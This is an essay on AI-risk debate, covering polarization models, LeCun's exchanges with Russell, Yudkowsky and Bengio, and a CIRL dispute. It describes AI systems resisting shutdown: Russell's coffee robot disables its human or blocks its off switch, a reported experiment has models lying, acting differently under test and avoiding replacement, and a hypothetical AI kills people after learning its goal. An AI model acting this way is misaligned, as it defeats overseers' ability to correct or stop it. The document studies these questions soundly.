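Banning quote-posts would not remove the audience, either. In the LessWrong discussion about X, one participant says they mostly write ordinary replies, aimed more at "convincing the audience" or "correcting the record" than at conversation. The participant finds this a bit sad but thinks it improves public discourse overall. That may be right. If onlookers are the people most likely to learn something, a reply written for them can be useful even when it does nothing for its recipient.

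### How people who share all their evidence can still split

Polarization can arise without short posts, distorted claims or an audience. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which honest researchers with the same goals see all the same evidence and still divide into lasting camps. Its real-world example is Lyme disease, where doctors disagree about whether the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics and whether longer courses help. Both sides want patients to recover and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence. By the 1990s Allen Steere, the rheumatologist who first identified the disease, was receiving death threats from patients.

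The simulated researchers choose between two actions. Everyone knows that action A works half the time. Action B is better, but nobody knows that at first. Each researcher starts with a random credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, that B is better. Those above 0.5 try B several times and share the results with everyone, while those below 0.5 stick with A, which produces no new information. Then everyone updates their credence, and the cycle repeats.

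If the researchers trust each other's reports completely, they always end up agreeing, usually on the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall's one change is to make the researchers less certain of a reported result the further the reporter's credence is from their own. This is somewhat reasonable, because if you think a colleague has gotten the question wrong, you have a reason to wonder about the colleague's data.

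Let H be the claim in dispute and E the reported result. The listener updates by this rule, which philosophers call Jeffrey conditionalization:

new credence in H = P(H | E) × t + P(H | not E) × (1 − t)

P(H | E) is the credence the listener would reach if certain that the result occurred, and P(H | not E) is the credence if certain that it did not. The remaining quantity, t, is how confident the listener is that the result occurred:

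t = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between the two people's credences, and P(E) is how likely the listener thought the result was before hearing the report. The multiplier m sets how quickly mistrust grows with distance. If m is 0, the listener fully trusts every report. Once d × m reaches 1, t equals P(E), so the report does not change the listener's credence.

Suppose a skeptic has a credence of 0.30 that a new kind of model tends to resist shutdown. A safety researcher whose credence is 0.90 reports a test result with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Before the report, the skeptic would have given that result a probability of 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.46. If the skeptic trusted the report fully, their credence would rise to 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39. If they were certain that the result had not occurred, it would fall to 0.12 / 0.54,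 or about 0.22.

The two people are 0.6 apart. With a multiplier of 1, t is 1 − 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.676. The new credence is 0.391 × 0.676 + 0.222 × 0.324, or about 0.34.

| Multiplier (m) | d × m | Confidence in the report (t) | Skeptic's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.676 | 0.34 |
| 1.67 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Up to the cutoff, the listener moves a fraction 1 − d × m of the distance they would have moved with full trust. With a multiplier of 1, the skeptic moves 40% as far. With a multiplier of about 1.67, the skeptic does not move at all, however good the test was. O'Connor and Weatherall also study a harsher version without the cutoff, in which people treat a distant opponent's report as a reason to believe the opposite. In that version, a multiplier of 2 would lower the skeptic's credence to 0.28.

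Mistrust can also reinforce itself. In one of the paper's examples, two people start at 0.6 and 0.3. The first gets a good result and rises to 0.88, while the second, who discounts it, rises only to 0.45. Both move toward the truth, but the gap between them grows from 0.3 to 0.43. With a multiplier of 2, which reproduces these numbers, the second person moves 40% as far as they would with full trust the first time, and only 14% as far the next time.

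O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with groups of 2 to 20. In the version where people ignore distant opponents, about half the runs ended in a lasting split, while 40% ended with everyone agreeing on the truth and 10% with everyone agreeing on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the percentages depend on the settings. The general pattern is more informative. With a multiplier of 1, the group always agrees eventually but takes two or three times as long on average. Above 1, permanent splits become possible, and greater mistrust leaves more people believing the wrong thing.

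This is a problem for the hope that X will help simply by showing each group the other's work, because everyone in the model already sees everything. Exposure helps only if readers give some weight to what they see, and on X the evidence usually comes with a name and often a known allegiance.

Mistrust matters less when readers can check a point themselves, as they could with the price of the ball in Trouche and colleagues' experiment. Readers find it much harder to confirm from a post that an unpublished test was run properly, so the model applies most strongly when they must take someone's word.

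### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include a platform where feeds are ranked and people mock opponents or gain followers, so it cannot show that X increases mistrust. Doctors in the Lyme dispute divided even though they could read one another's published studies.

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, researchers also report only honest data. They acknowledge that discounting evidence can protect a community when some sources try to mislead it, as the tobacco industry did over smoking, and they cite another model in which researchers do better when they can learn to ignore a biased source. If Johnston is right that industry insiders have boosted attacks on people who warn about AI, then readers have good reason to distrust some of what they see on X. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest judging sources by whether their evidence persistently differs from most other evidence. This is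 harder than judging them by their opinions but less likely to split a community.

The simulated researchers share results but not arguments. They cannot ask each other questions, find the crux of their disagreement or come to respect an opponent for admitting a mistake. They also know each other's exact credences and can test action B as often as they like, whereas no one can repeatedly test whether superintelligence would escape human control.

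Critics who apply the model to X need a reason to think that posts there make people more mistrustful, and *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* offers one. It defines a bad vibe as a heightened expectation that other people are acting in bad faith, which in the model would mean a larger multiplier. It argues that an opinion about two leaders' hatred for each other does little damage in a private conversation with an outsider, but far more in a high-profile post addressed to one of them. Its example is a 2026 post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. None of the top replies asked whether saying so helped.

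Several commenters defended such bluntness. One argued that people who weigh every statement for its effect on harmony will end up distorting the truth. For example, governments make plans that assume AI companies will cooperate, so they need to know if the companies' leaders cannot stand each other. Another wrote that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies, and that those warning about the danger should say so. But a third replied that calling AI researchers evil makes them less willing to reconsider the risks. The last two can both be right, since someone who sincerely calls researchers enemies may lose the chance to persuade them.

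### Where the two views part

Defenders and critics of arguing on X could agree on much of this and still draw opposite conclusions. They differ on four points.

- Whether opponents find their cruxes. Defenders expect an opponent to spot the weak premise that friends overlook. Critics expect the two sides to argue over simplified claims that neither holds. The records of actual exchanges between researchers can show which happens.
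- Whether people can revise in public. Defenders value a permanent record because it lets readers hold people to their predictions. Critics think the same record, in front of an audience from one's own camp, makes it costly to admit an error.
- Whether the platform itself hardens belief. People bring mistrust to X from elsewhere, so critics have to show that the feed or the quote-post adds to it. Experiments can test this by changing what people see and leaving the rest alone.
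- Whether any other format does better. If X harms technical argument, moving elsewhere helps only if the alternative does less harm. Even in an open letter, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

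## Yann LeCun's exchanges with Russell, Yudkowsky and Bengio, 2019 to 2026

Yann LeCun has argued about AI catastrophe in public for at least ten years, with several opponents and on two platforms, which makes him a good case for checking whether opponents find each other's cruxes. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that robots could take over the world only after many stupid engineering mistakes. He compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off, and added that any such risk was at least a few decades away. LeCun marked the post as not entirely serious, but he later made much the same argument in earnest.

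### Russell's coffee robot, 2019

In September 2019, LeCun posted a link on Facebook to "Don't Fear the Terminator", his *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans got that drive from evolution, they wrote, and AI did not evolve. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the argument that followed in the comments.

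A reader named Elliot Olds complained that LeCun had never addressed instrumental convergence, and gave the example of an AI that resists shutdown so it can keep making money on the stock market. Stuart Russell made the point more precise with a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its reward. His coffee robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best policy is to press the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere.

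Yoshua Bengio then asked LeCun directly for his response. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, and in this thread he acted as an informal moderator. LeCun gave five answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
- Only someone unbelievably stupid would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it.
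- Designers can build in a way to add new terms to the objective later, much as education and law shape people.
- Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

LeCun denied that anyone would build Russell's robot, but he did not deny that it would press the button. Zador disputed the robot's calculation. He wrote that killing humans is risky for a robot because they may fight back, and that an all-powerful robot would have other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

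Russell asked sarcastically whether 2 + 2 had stopped being 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He had specified a model, and in that model pressing the button was optimal. He added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers want to prevent. LeCun returned to his car analogy, saying that cars without brakes would kill people but asking why anyone would leave out the brakes.

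The argument improved when it turned to real systems. Russell said people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, which LeCun had said only a fool would do. LeCun thought it proved his own point, because the company had noticed a side effect and fixed it, as engineers do. They agreed that Facebook had made the change but disagreed about whether people could make the same kind of repair to a much more capable machine. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern in their podcast interviews.

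Bengio objected that a system smarter than people might foil their attempts to set its objective. LeCun answered that people could build an equally powerful AI to set the objective, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces fake images, for example, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who knew these systems well, replied that discriminators tend to be biased. A generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing the same thing over and over, so one AI's judgment may be a poor objective for another. This was the kind of flaw that an expert opponent can find, and LeCun did not dispute it.

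LeCun also did not respond to Russell's counterexample to his claim that existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell argued that fossil fuel companies had endangered humanity through climate change by pursuing profit, though nobody designed them to do so. LeCun could have questioned whether climate change threatens human existence. In 2023 he was still writing that AI systems would have to be specifically designed to take over.

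Throughout the thread, Bengio summarized each side's position and invited corrections. Zador accepted much of his summary and agreed that aligning AI with human values is an important, unsolved problem. LeCun corrected the part about defensive AI, which he said would be like police with authority only over other AIs. Near the end, he suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, must do so when harm appears, and should have an easy way to teach it small changes. He thought this left the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

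This is very nearly a crux, because LeCun would lose his main reason for confidence if he came to believe that people would often be unable to modify a bad objective. Instrumental convergence bears on that question, since a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee has the same reason to stop people from rewriting that objective as it has to stop them from switching it off.

### What Alex Turner thought they had missed

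Alex Turner, a safety researcher, had spent that summer trying to prove mathematical results about instrumental convergence. When he reviewed the thread more than a year later, he called it "really, really confused". He did not think anyone had significantly changed their mind, and he thought all of them had overlooked the question they should have been asking. Given a realistic environment, and given what one believes about the objectives an AI might have, how probable is it that seeking power is the best way to achieve them? (For an AI that picks up habits in training instead of calculating the best action, the question becomes how probable it is that training produces power-seeking.)

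The coffee robot shows why this matters. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect a reward of 1 − p. If disabling the human costs nothing, the robot can expect 1 by doing so, and it presses the button however small p is. Now add a probability r that people retaliate and stop the delivery, which was Zador's objection, and a penalty c in the objective for disabling a human, which was LeCun's safeguard. Disabling the human is now worth 1 − r − c, so the robot presses the button only if

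p > r + c

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the human interferes.

| What the robot does | r | c | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | – | – | 0.99 |
| Disables the human, as in Russell's model | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Disables the human, who may retaliate | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Disables the human despite a penalty | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Blocks its off switch, which nobody thought to penalize | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

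Russell was right about his model, and LeCun and Zador were right that small changes to it reverse the result. The last row shows the difficulty for LeCun, which is that a penalty on one harmful action does nothing about the others, and a more capable robot will find more of them. Russell's example proves that a harmful action can be optimal, but not that it usually will be. Finding out whether it usually is would require considering the objectives people are likely to write and the actions a capable AI is likely to have, which is what Turner wanted them to argue about. Tarsney's later method of drawing goals at random is one attempt to answer that question.

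Turner's diagnosis seems right, but his verdict on the thread is a little harsh. Zador did talk about likelihood when he wrote that killing everyone would be optimal in almost no scenarios, though he gave no way of counting them. LeCun's closing statement was also about the size of a risk. And Turner had a stake in the matter, since he had spent the intervening months developing the mathematics he thought the debate lacked.

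LeCun had argued that orangutans, which are not social animals, do not try to dominate, so instrumental goals must drive behavior much less than built-in ones do. Turner thought this claimed too much, but he saw some merit in the argument. If some fairly intelligent animals do not seek power, he reasoned, perhaps engineers can build intelligent machines that do not seek it either. Someone else pointed out that male orangutans fight, occasionally to the death.

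Onlookers may have gained more than the participants. One reader of *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* wrote that the skeptics' comments had moved them toward thinking that people would notice obvious alignment problems and that the danger lay mostly in subtle ones. The same reader called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and would never have found this one had someone not copied it elsewhere.

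Another reader matched LeCun's five answers to existing research programs, such as those on confining AI and getting it to accept correction, and complained that each problem is much harder than LeCun made it sound. A third reader described the disagreement more clearly than anyone in the original thread. According to this reader, both sides agree that AI needs safeguards, but skeptics expect engineers to work them out while building the technology, as they did with cars, and safety researchers think that with AI this will be too late.

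### LeCun and Yudkowsky on Twitter, 2023

In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter that asked labs to pause, LeCun argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter. He said that calling smarter-than-human AI an existential threat is itself dangerous and irresponsible. He argued that people already live with corporations, which are more capable than any individual, and control them with laws.

Yudkowsky replied that combining many people does not produce a superintelligence. He granted that all of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one defender with a spear, but he was not sure that together they were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension. If he is right, the success of corporate law is little guide to controlling a machine that outthinks everyone.

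This was a direct answer to LeCun's argument, and readers of a transcript continued the discussion. One mentioned the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team. Another replied that most economic work is more like an army than a chess game, since more people can do more things at once. Others doubted that law had controlled corporations so well, citing the East India Company, which raised armies and took over a good part of the world.

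Other parts of the exchange had nothing to do with how AI will behave. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that Facebook, where LeCun was a senior employee, had itself contributed to plenty of teenage depression. LeCun said that doing a PhD and getting work through peer review teaches people not to delude themselves, an apparent dig at Yudkowsky, who has no doctorate.

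LeCun has raised his worry about young people on other occasions. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* traces another of his outbursts to messages from supporters of PauseAI, a campaign group, who described months of grief and trouble sleeping. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he still calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" as well as wrong. But a warning can make people miserable and still be correct, so the harm he describes cannot settle the technical question.

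The two men also had different events in mind. LeCun called a "hard takeoff", in which an AI quickly goes from modest to overwhelming ability, "utterly impossible". He wrote that, at worst, people would fail to make advanced AI safe and so would not deploy it. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says people like Yudkowsky imagine that a slightly flawed system will take over as soon as someone turns it on. He compares this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. The comparison assumes that engineers can safely find the flaws through testing, but Yudkowsky worries that tests on weaker systems may not reveal what a smarter one will do, and that nobody would be left to learn from a fatal mistake.

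One commenter on the transcript identified the crux well, writing that the disagreement was really about how much warning people will get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop building AI if it could not make it safe, not about corporate law. The first part is close to the forecast about gradual progress that Koçak and colleagues found at the root of LeCun's dispute with Yampolskiy. The second is a claim about institutions, which outsiders could try to check against what companies have done when their products caused harm.

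Third parties corrected at least two errors around this exchange. The blogger who preserved the transcript had written that LeCun thought AI posed zero threat, but edited the line after a commenter objected that the linked post did not say so. On Facebook, LeCun wrote that neither Bengio nor Hinton thought AI had any significant chance of killing everyone. Scott Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun then retreated to a narrower claim about sudden takeovers.

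Most commenters were more interested in LeCun himself. Some called him a troll, and some suspected that he wrote with Meta's human resources department in mind or that his salary kept him from seeing the problem. One guessed that he felt too superior to try hard, and would think more carefully if a ban on large models gained support. Another replied that he might only think of cleverer reasons for the same conclusion. A few were more charitable and noted that the kind of AI he hoped to build might make safety look like ordinary engineering, as it is for self-driving cars. The blogger decided that LeCun was arguing in bad faith and promised not to cover him again unless circumstances changed substantially. Most of these people were already worried about AI, and the main effect of the exchange on many of them seems to have been a lower opinion of LeCun.

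A month later, Critch (2023), in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, blamed his own camp for this. He had once found LeCun's views thoughtful, and had often agreed with him that good laws would be crucial to making AI safe, an argument that mostly drew ridicule on Twitter. He wrote that from about 2015 to 2020, many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, and that the quality of LeCun's public statements fell. This is Critch's own recollection, and he admits the dates may be off. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, so he is unlikely to have favored the argument about laws because it was comforting.

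### LeCun and Bengio on Facebook, October 2023

In another Facebook post that October, LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up if they doubted extinction scenarios or believed that people could make AI safe, and if they thought open-source AI was the best way to do it. He was rallying supporters more than making an argument. The post drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. Bengio was no longer a moderator by then, having faced LeCun on stage in the Munk debate that June.

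He answered LeCun's points in order. He wrote that the issue was prudence, not belief in particular scenarios, and that nobody had given him a credible argument that people would be safe with powerful AI whose goals did not match theirs. People did have a choice about how to build AI, he wrote, but they were investing 50 to 100 times more in making it capable than in safety and governance. He compared open-sourcing future systems to handing out dangerous weapons, and pointed out that governments do not let just anyone build nuclear bombs or fly passenger jets.

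LeCun replied that researchers should design AI for safety instead of imagining catastrophes. He said plenty of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable. He also rejected the comparison with weapons, arguing that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to do harm. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins and Microsoft, defended the comparison. Bengio agreed with Eisner and added that restricting access to powerful systems could reduce the risk, though not to zero.

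In their disagreement about spending on safety, LeCun and Bengio probably did not mean the same thing by the word. LeCun could count an engineer's work to stop a chatbot from giving wrong answers as safety, because it makes the chatbot more reliable, but Bengio might not. If they had agreed on a definition, they could have looked for a figure to settle the question. The disagreement mattered to policy at the time because Bengio had just co-written a paper that asked companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reported.

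They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Bengio wanted a good argument that advanced AI would be safe before people built it. LeCun wanted a plausible design for advanced AI before people worried about it, and had said in both 2019 and April 2023 that without one they were discussing the sex of angels. No fact about AI can settle which demand is right, because the answer depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Bengio had recognized this in 2019, when he suggested that a 99.9% chance of success might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. Readers could learn a good deal from this thread about what each man wanted, but less about which failed prediction would change either man's mind.

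LeCun was rougher on X. On October 29, according to DailyAI, the physicist Max Tegmark posted that he would love to hear LeCun "make arguments rather than acronyms", and that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the case for existential risk. LeCun responded by criticizing others in turn, including the heads of rival labs. A collection of his posts, hosted on the developer site Hugging Face, includes what appears to be a quote-post from around the same time. The quoted list, "The psychology of AI alarmists", calls Bengio a hopelessly naive idealist and belittles Russell's work. LeCun commented, as a mock confession, that he had giggled.

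On Facebook LeCun gave Bengio reasons, and on X he shared a joke about him. This is about the closest LeCun's record comes to a controlled comparison, since the dispute and the season were the same, but it is still a loose one because Tegmark had provoked him and Bengio was an old friend. VentureBeat reported that the "godfathers" of AI said the debate had not diminished their friendship. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asks how rational colleagues who share humanist values can disagree so strongly, and his answer includes a plea for humility. The joke LeCun shared on X suggests one obstacle to that humility.

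### Whether AI systems should have goals, 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and LeCun both attended the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, where Bengio spoke. They then argued on Facebook about whether AI systems should have goals at all. LeCun had left Meta, and *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) reports that he appeared as executive chairman of his new company, AMI Labs, and called the obsession with human-level AI overhyped.

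Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) summarizes Bengio's talk. He described controlled experiments in which AI systems tried to resist shutdown while pursuing an objective, lied, behaved differently when they knew they were being tested, and crossed ethical lines to avoid being replaced. He argued that telling such systems to be helpful and harmless is not enough. As an alternative, he proposed "Scientist AI", a system that understands and predicts the world but has no goals or intentions.

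Suppose a government asks an AI system whether a bank will fail. A system with a stake in the outcome might choose its answer for its effect, since a confident yes could start a run on the bank. Bengio wants a system that does not choose its predictions for their effects. It would estimate what is likely to happen, and people would decide what to do. Russell argues that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. His argument does not apply to Bengio's system, which has no goal that being switched off would frustrate.

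LeCun wants to keep AI's goals and control them. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes his plan for "objective-driven" AI with built-in guardrails, which he thinks would make it safe by construction. Such a system would use a model of the world to predict the results of different actions, then choose the action that best meets its objective without breaking a guardrail. Today's language models produce text one piece at a time without this step, and developers can only train them to behave well and hope the training holds. The plan develops LeCun's 2019 view that designers should write safeguards into the objective and leave part of it open to training.

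The two designs are more similar than they seem from the argument. Both start from a system that predicts the world, and neither man trusts today's language models as they are. LeCun adds an objective to the predictor, which Bengio refuses to do. They probably disagree mainly about whether people can write guardrails that constrain a planner smarter than themselves. In the coffee example, each guardrail is a penalty c on some harmful action, and LeCun's planner would be safe only if its designers had thought of every action worth penalizing or could add the missing penalties in time. If they could do that, Bengio would have much less reason to build a system without goals.

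Bengio's proposal also has a weak point. People want AI to do things for them, and anyone with a very good predictor could ask it which plan would work best and have another program carry out that plan. The two programs together would be an agent, and avoiding this would require everyone with access to the predictor to refrain from combining them. Bengio's worry about human recklessness, which he had raised in 2019, therefore applies to his own proposal.

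The experiments he cited bear on the old argument with Russell. In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then did their task with no way to deviate from it. That was a fair description at the time, but it does not fit a model that schemes to avoid replacement. It's less clear that these models resist for the reason Russell gave, which is that shutdown would keep them from their goal. They learned from human writing, and humans resist being replaced, so the models could be imitating people instead. LeCun can also object that language models are the wrong kind of system to judge by, but his own design, a planner that searches for the best way to meet an objective, is closer to Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is.

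LeCun's statements in the following months give no sign that the thread reduced the disagreement. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said that companies like Anthropic were lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying that anyone who blocks the technology because it seems dangerous is "a medieval obscurantist". He dismissed security fears with the 2019 argument that people notice problems and repair them, saying that email brought spam and scams and people fixed those too.

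### What changed, and why the first thread went best

LeCun revised one belief, about timing. In 2016 he put any risk at least a few decades away, and according to Digital Watch he later said that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though not through language models. He did not become less confident that people can control it. His view of the risk evidently does not depend on timing, so opponents are wasting their effort when they try to persuade him that AI is coming soon.

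Bengio's views changed far more. In 2019 he thought it unclear whether people could solve the alignment problem but reasonable to expect that they would, and he agreed with LeCun that the real issues were unlike the Terminator scenarios in the media. By October 2023 he was telling LeCun that denying the risks would not help. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that his apprehension had grown as ChatGPT and similar models made giant leaps, and that the risks kept him up at night when he thought about his grandson. He did not credit any opponent with changing his mind. The largest change of view in these seven years came from watching the technology, although the 2019 thread may have given him the arguments he later found convincing.

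Tone explains little of the difference between these exchanges. Russell was sarcastic in 2019, and before that he had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun complained in the thread that Russell had called him stupid. The two still got closer to a crux than LeCun and Bengio did in October 2023, when Bengio was blunt but didn't mock anyone.

Length seems to be helpful but not sufficient. LeCun could not have fitted his five answers or his list of agreements into a short post, but the October thread also had plenty of room and produced no such list.

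The remaining possible explanation is moderation. In 2019 Bengio, whom both sides respected, put Russell's argument to LeCun as a question, restated each position and let people correct him. LeCun's list came after that. No one is known to have done the same in the later exchanges, partly because Bengio had become one of the opponents. But the 2019 thread had other advantages. It started from a single toy model, while the October thread also covered funding and open source, at a time when governments were deciding what to regulate. There are too few exchanges to tell how much of the difference was due to Bengio. Moderating would also be harder on X, where quote-posts split an argument across separate threads.

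## A dispute on X over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Oliver Habryka argued on X itself, with nobody to moderate. Hadfield-Menell is an AI safety researcher at MIT, and Habryka runs LessWrong. Both belong to the broad safety camp, so this was a quarrel between an academic and the more insular community that grew up outside universities. It ran for five days, probably in 2025. (Andrew Critch, who joined in, said that about two years had passed since GPT-4 came out, which was in March 2023.)

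They argued over how LessWrong had received cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an idea that Hadfield-Menell published in 2016 with Stuart Russell and two other colleagues at Berkeley.

### A machine that has to learn its goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way for a machine to work out what people want by watching what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two problems with it. First, a robot that sees people get coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee itself, which it should not. Second, the method assumes people do each task as efficiently as they can, which rules out teaching. For example, someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare supplies are.

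Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Because both gain when the robot learns what the human wants, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach without being told to.

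In the paper's office supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If people always make whatever they like best, the robot can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess is then 0.25, and it makes 90 staples. She does better by making one of each, which shows the robot that she cares about both.

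| The human makes | Value to her now | The robot then makes | Value to her later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 afterward. The same arithmetic shows when teaching is worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) to her, while starting with one of each leads to a total value of 51 for any θ. She should therefore make one of each once θ reaches 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips above 51/92, or about 0.55.

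### Fully updated deference

A robot that is unsure of its goal may also have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 70% chance that they are rubbish and a 30% chance that the owner needs them. Throwing them out has a value to her of 10 if they are rubbish and −20 if she needs them.

| What the robot does | Expected value if the owner always judges correctly | Expected value if she errs 10% of the time |
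|---|---|---|
| Throws the papers out at once | 1 | 1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Announces its plan and lets her stop it | 7 | 5.7 |
| Disables its off switch, finds out for itself whether she needs the papers, then decides | 7 | 7 |

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues compared the first three options in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They proved that if the human chooses rationally, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does strictly better if it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad for her. The robot has less reason to wait if it is nearly certain how the plan will turn out or if she is unreliable. They note, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

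The last row suggests an objection that the paper's conclusion acknowledges. In the model, the robot can learn about its goal only from whether the human presses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, generalized this into the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine has a reason to defer to people only while they know something about its goal that it does not. Once it has learned all it can from them, that reason disappears, and a machine that expects this has a reason to resist shutdown now. This is harmful mainly if the machine has learned the wrong goal. That can happen if people give it the wrong rule for inferring goals from behavior, and more evidence may not correct the error.

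Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the color. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favorite color, and after they say red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

Russell and Yudkowsky both replied to that post. Russell thought the example rested on a misunderstanding of the proposal, because an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He added that if the AI settled on a goal 0.1% off the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they wanted. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking questions when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought any inference rule people can currently write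 down would leave an AI far from human values. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, declined to pick a winner but said their disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

### An anecdote nobody could check

Hadfield-Menell argued on X that LessWrong drives away researchers who start from different assumptions. When he was a graduate student, he wrote, an economist published a paper on AI alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. The paper derived a conclusion from an assumption, and commenters kept objecting that the assumption was false instead of asking what followed from it. The economist asked Hadfield-Menell what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again.

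Habryka asked for a link. Hadfield-Menell refused because it would identify the economist, and Habryka guessed that the story was "largely misrepresentative". Neither position is unreasonable, since Hadfield-Menell was keeping a confidence and Habryka had spent years moderating arguments in which an aggrieved person gave only their own side. But readers could judge the story only by trusting one man or the other, which is how camps form in O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

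Jan Kulveit, another safety researcher, gave an example that people could read. Yudkowsky had begun a comment on one of Kulveit's LessWrong posts by announcing "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Habryka agreed that the comment was rude but denied that Yudkowsky had confused an assumption with a conclusion. Kulveit explained why he thought Yudkowsky had. They did not reach agreement, but they were at least arguing about the same text.

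Hadfield-Menell then offered CIRL as a case he could discuss in detail. He said that for ten years people from the LessWrong community had come to his lab and approached him at conferences to persuade him that CIRL does not solve alignment. He said he had never thought it did and had meant it as a language for describing a class of alignment problems precisely, but hardly anyone would believe him.

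Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL, and that at least five researchers had worked on it full-time for years. He said he had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject. He asked what more the community could have done, and said he wished it had given CIRL less attention.

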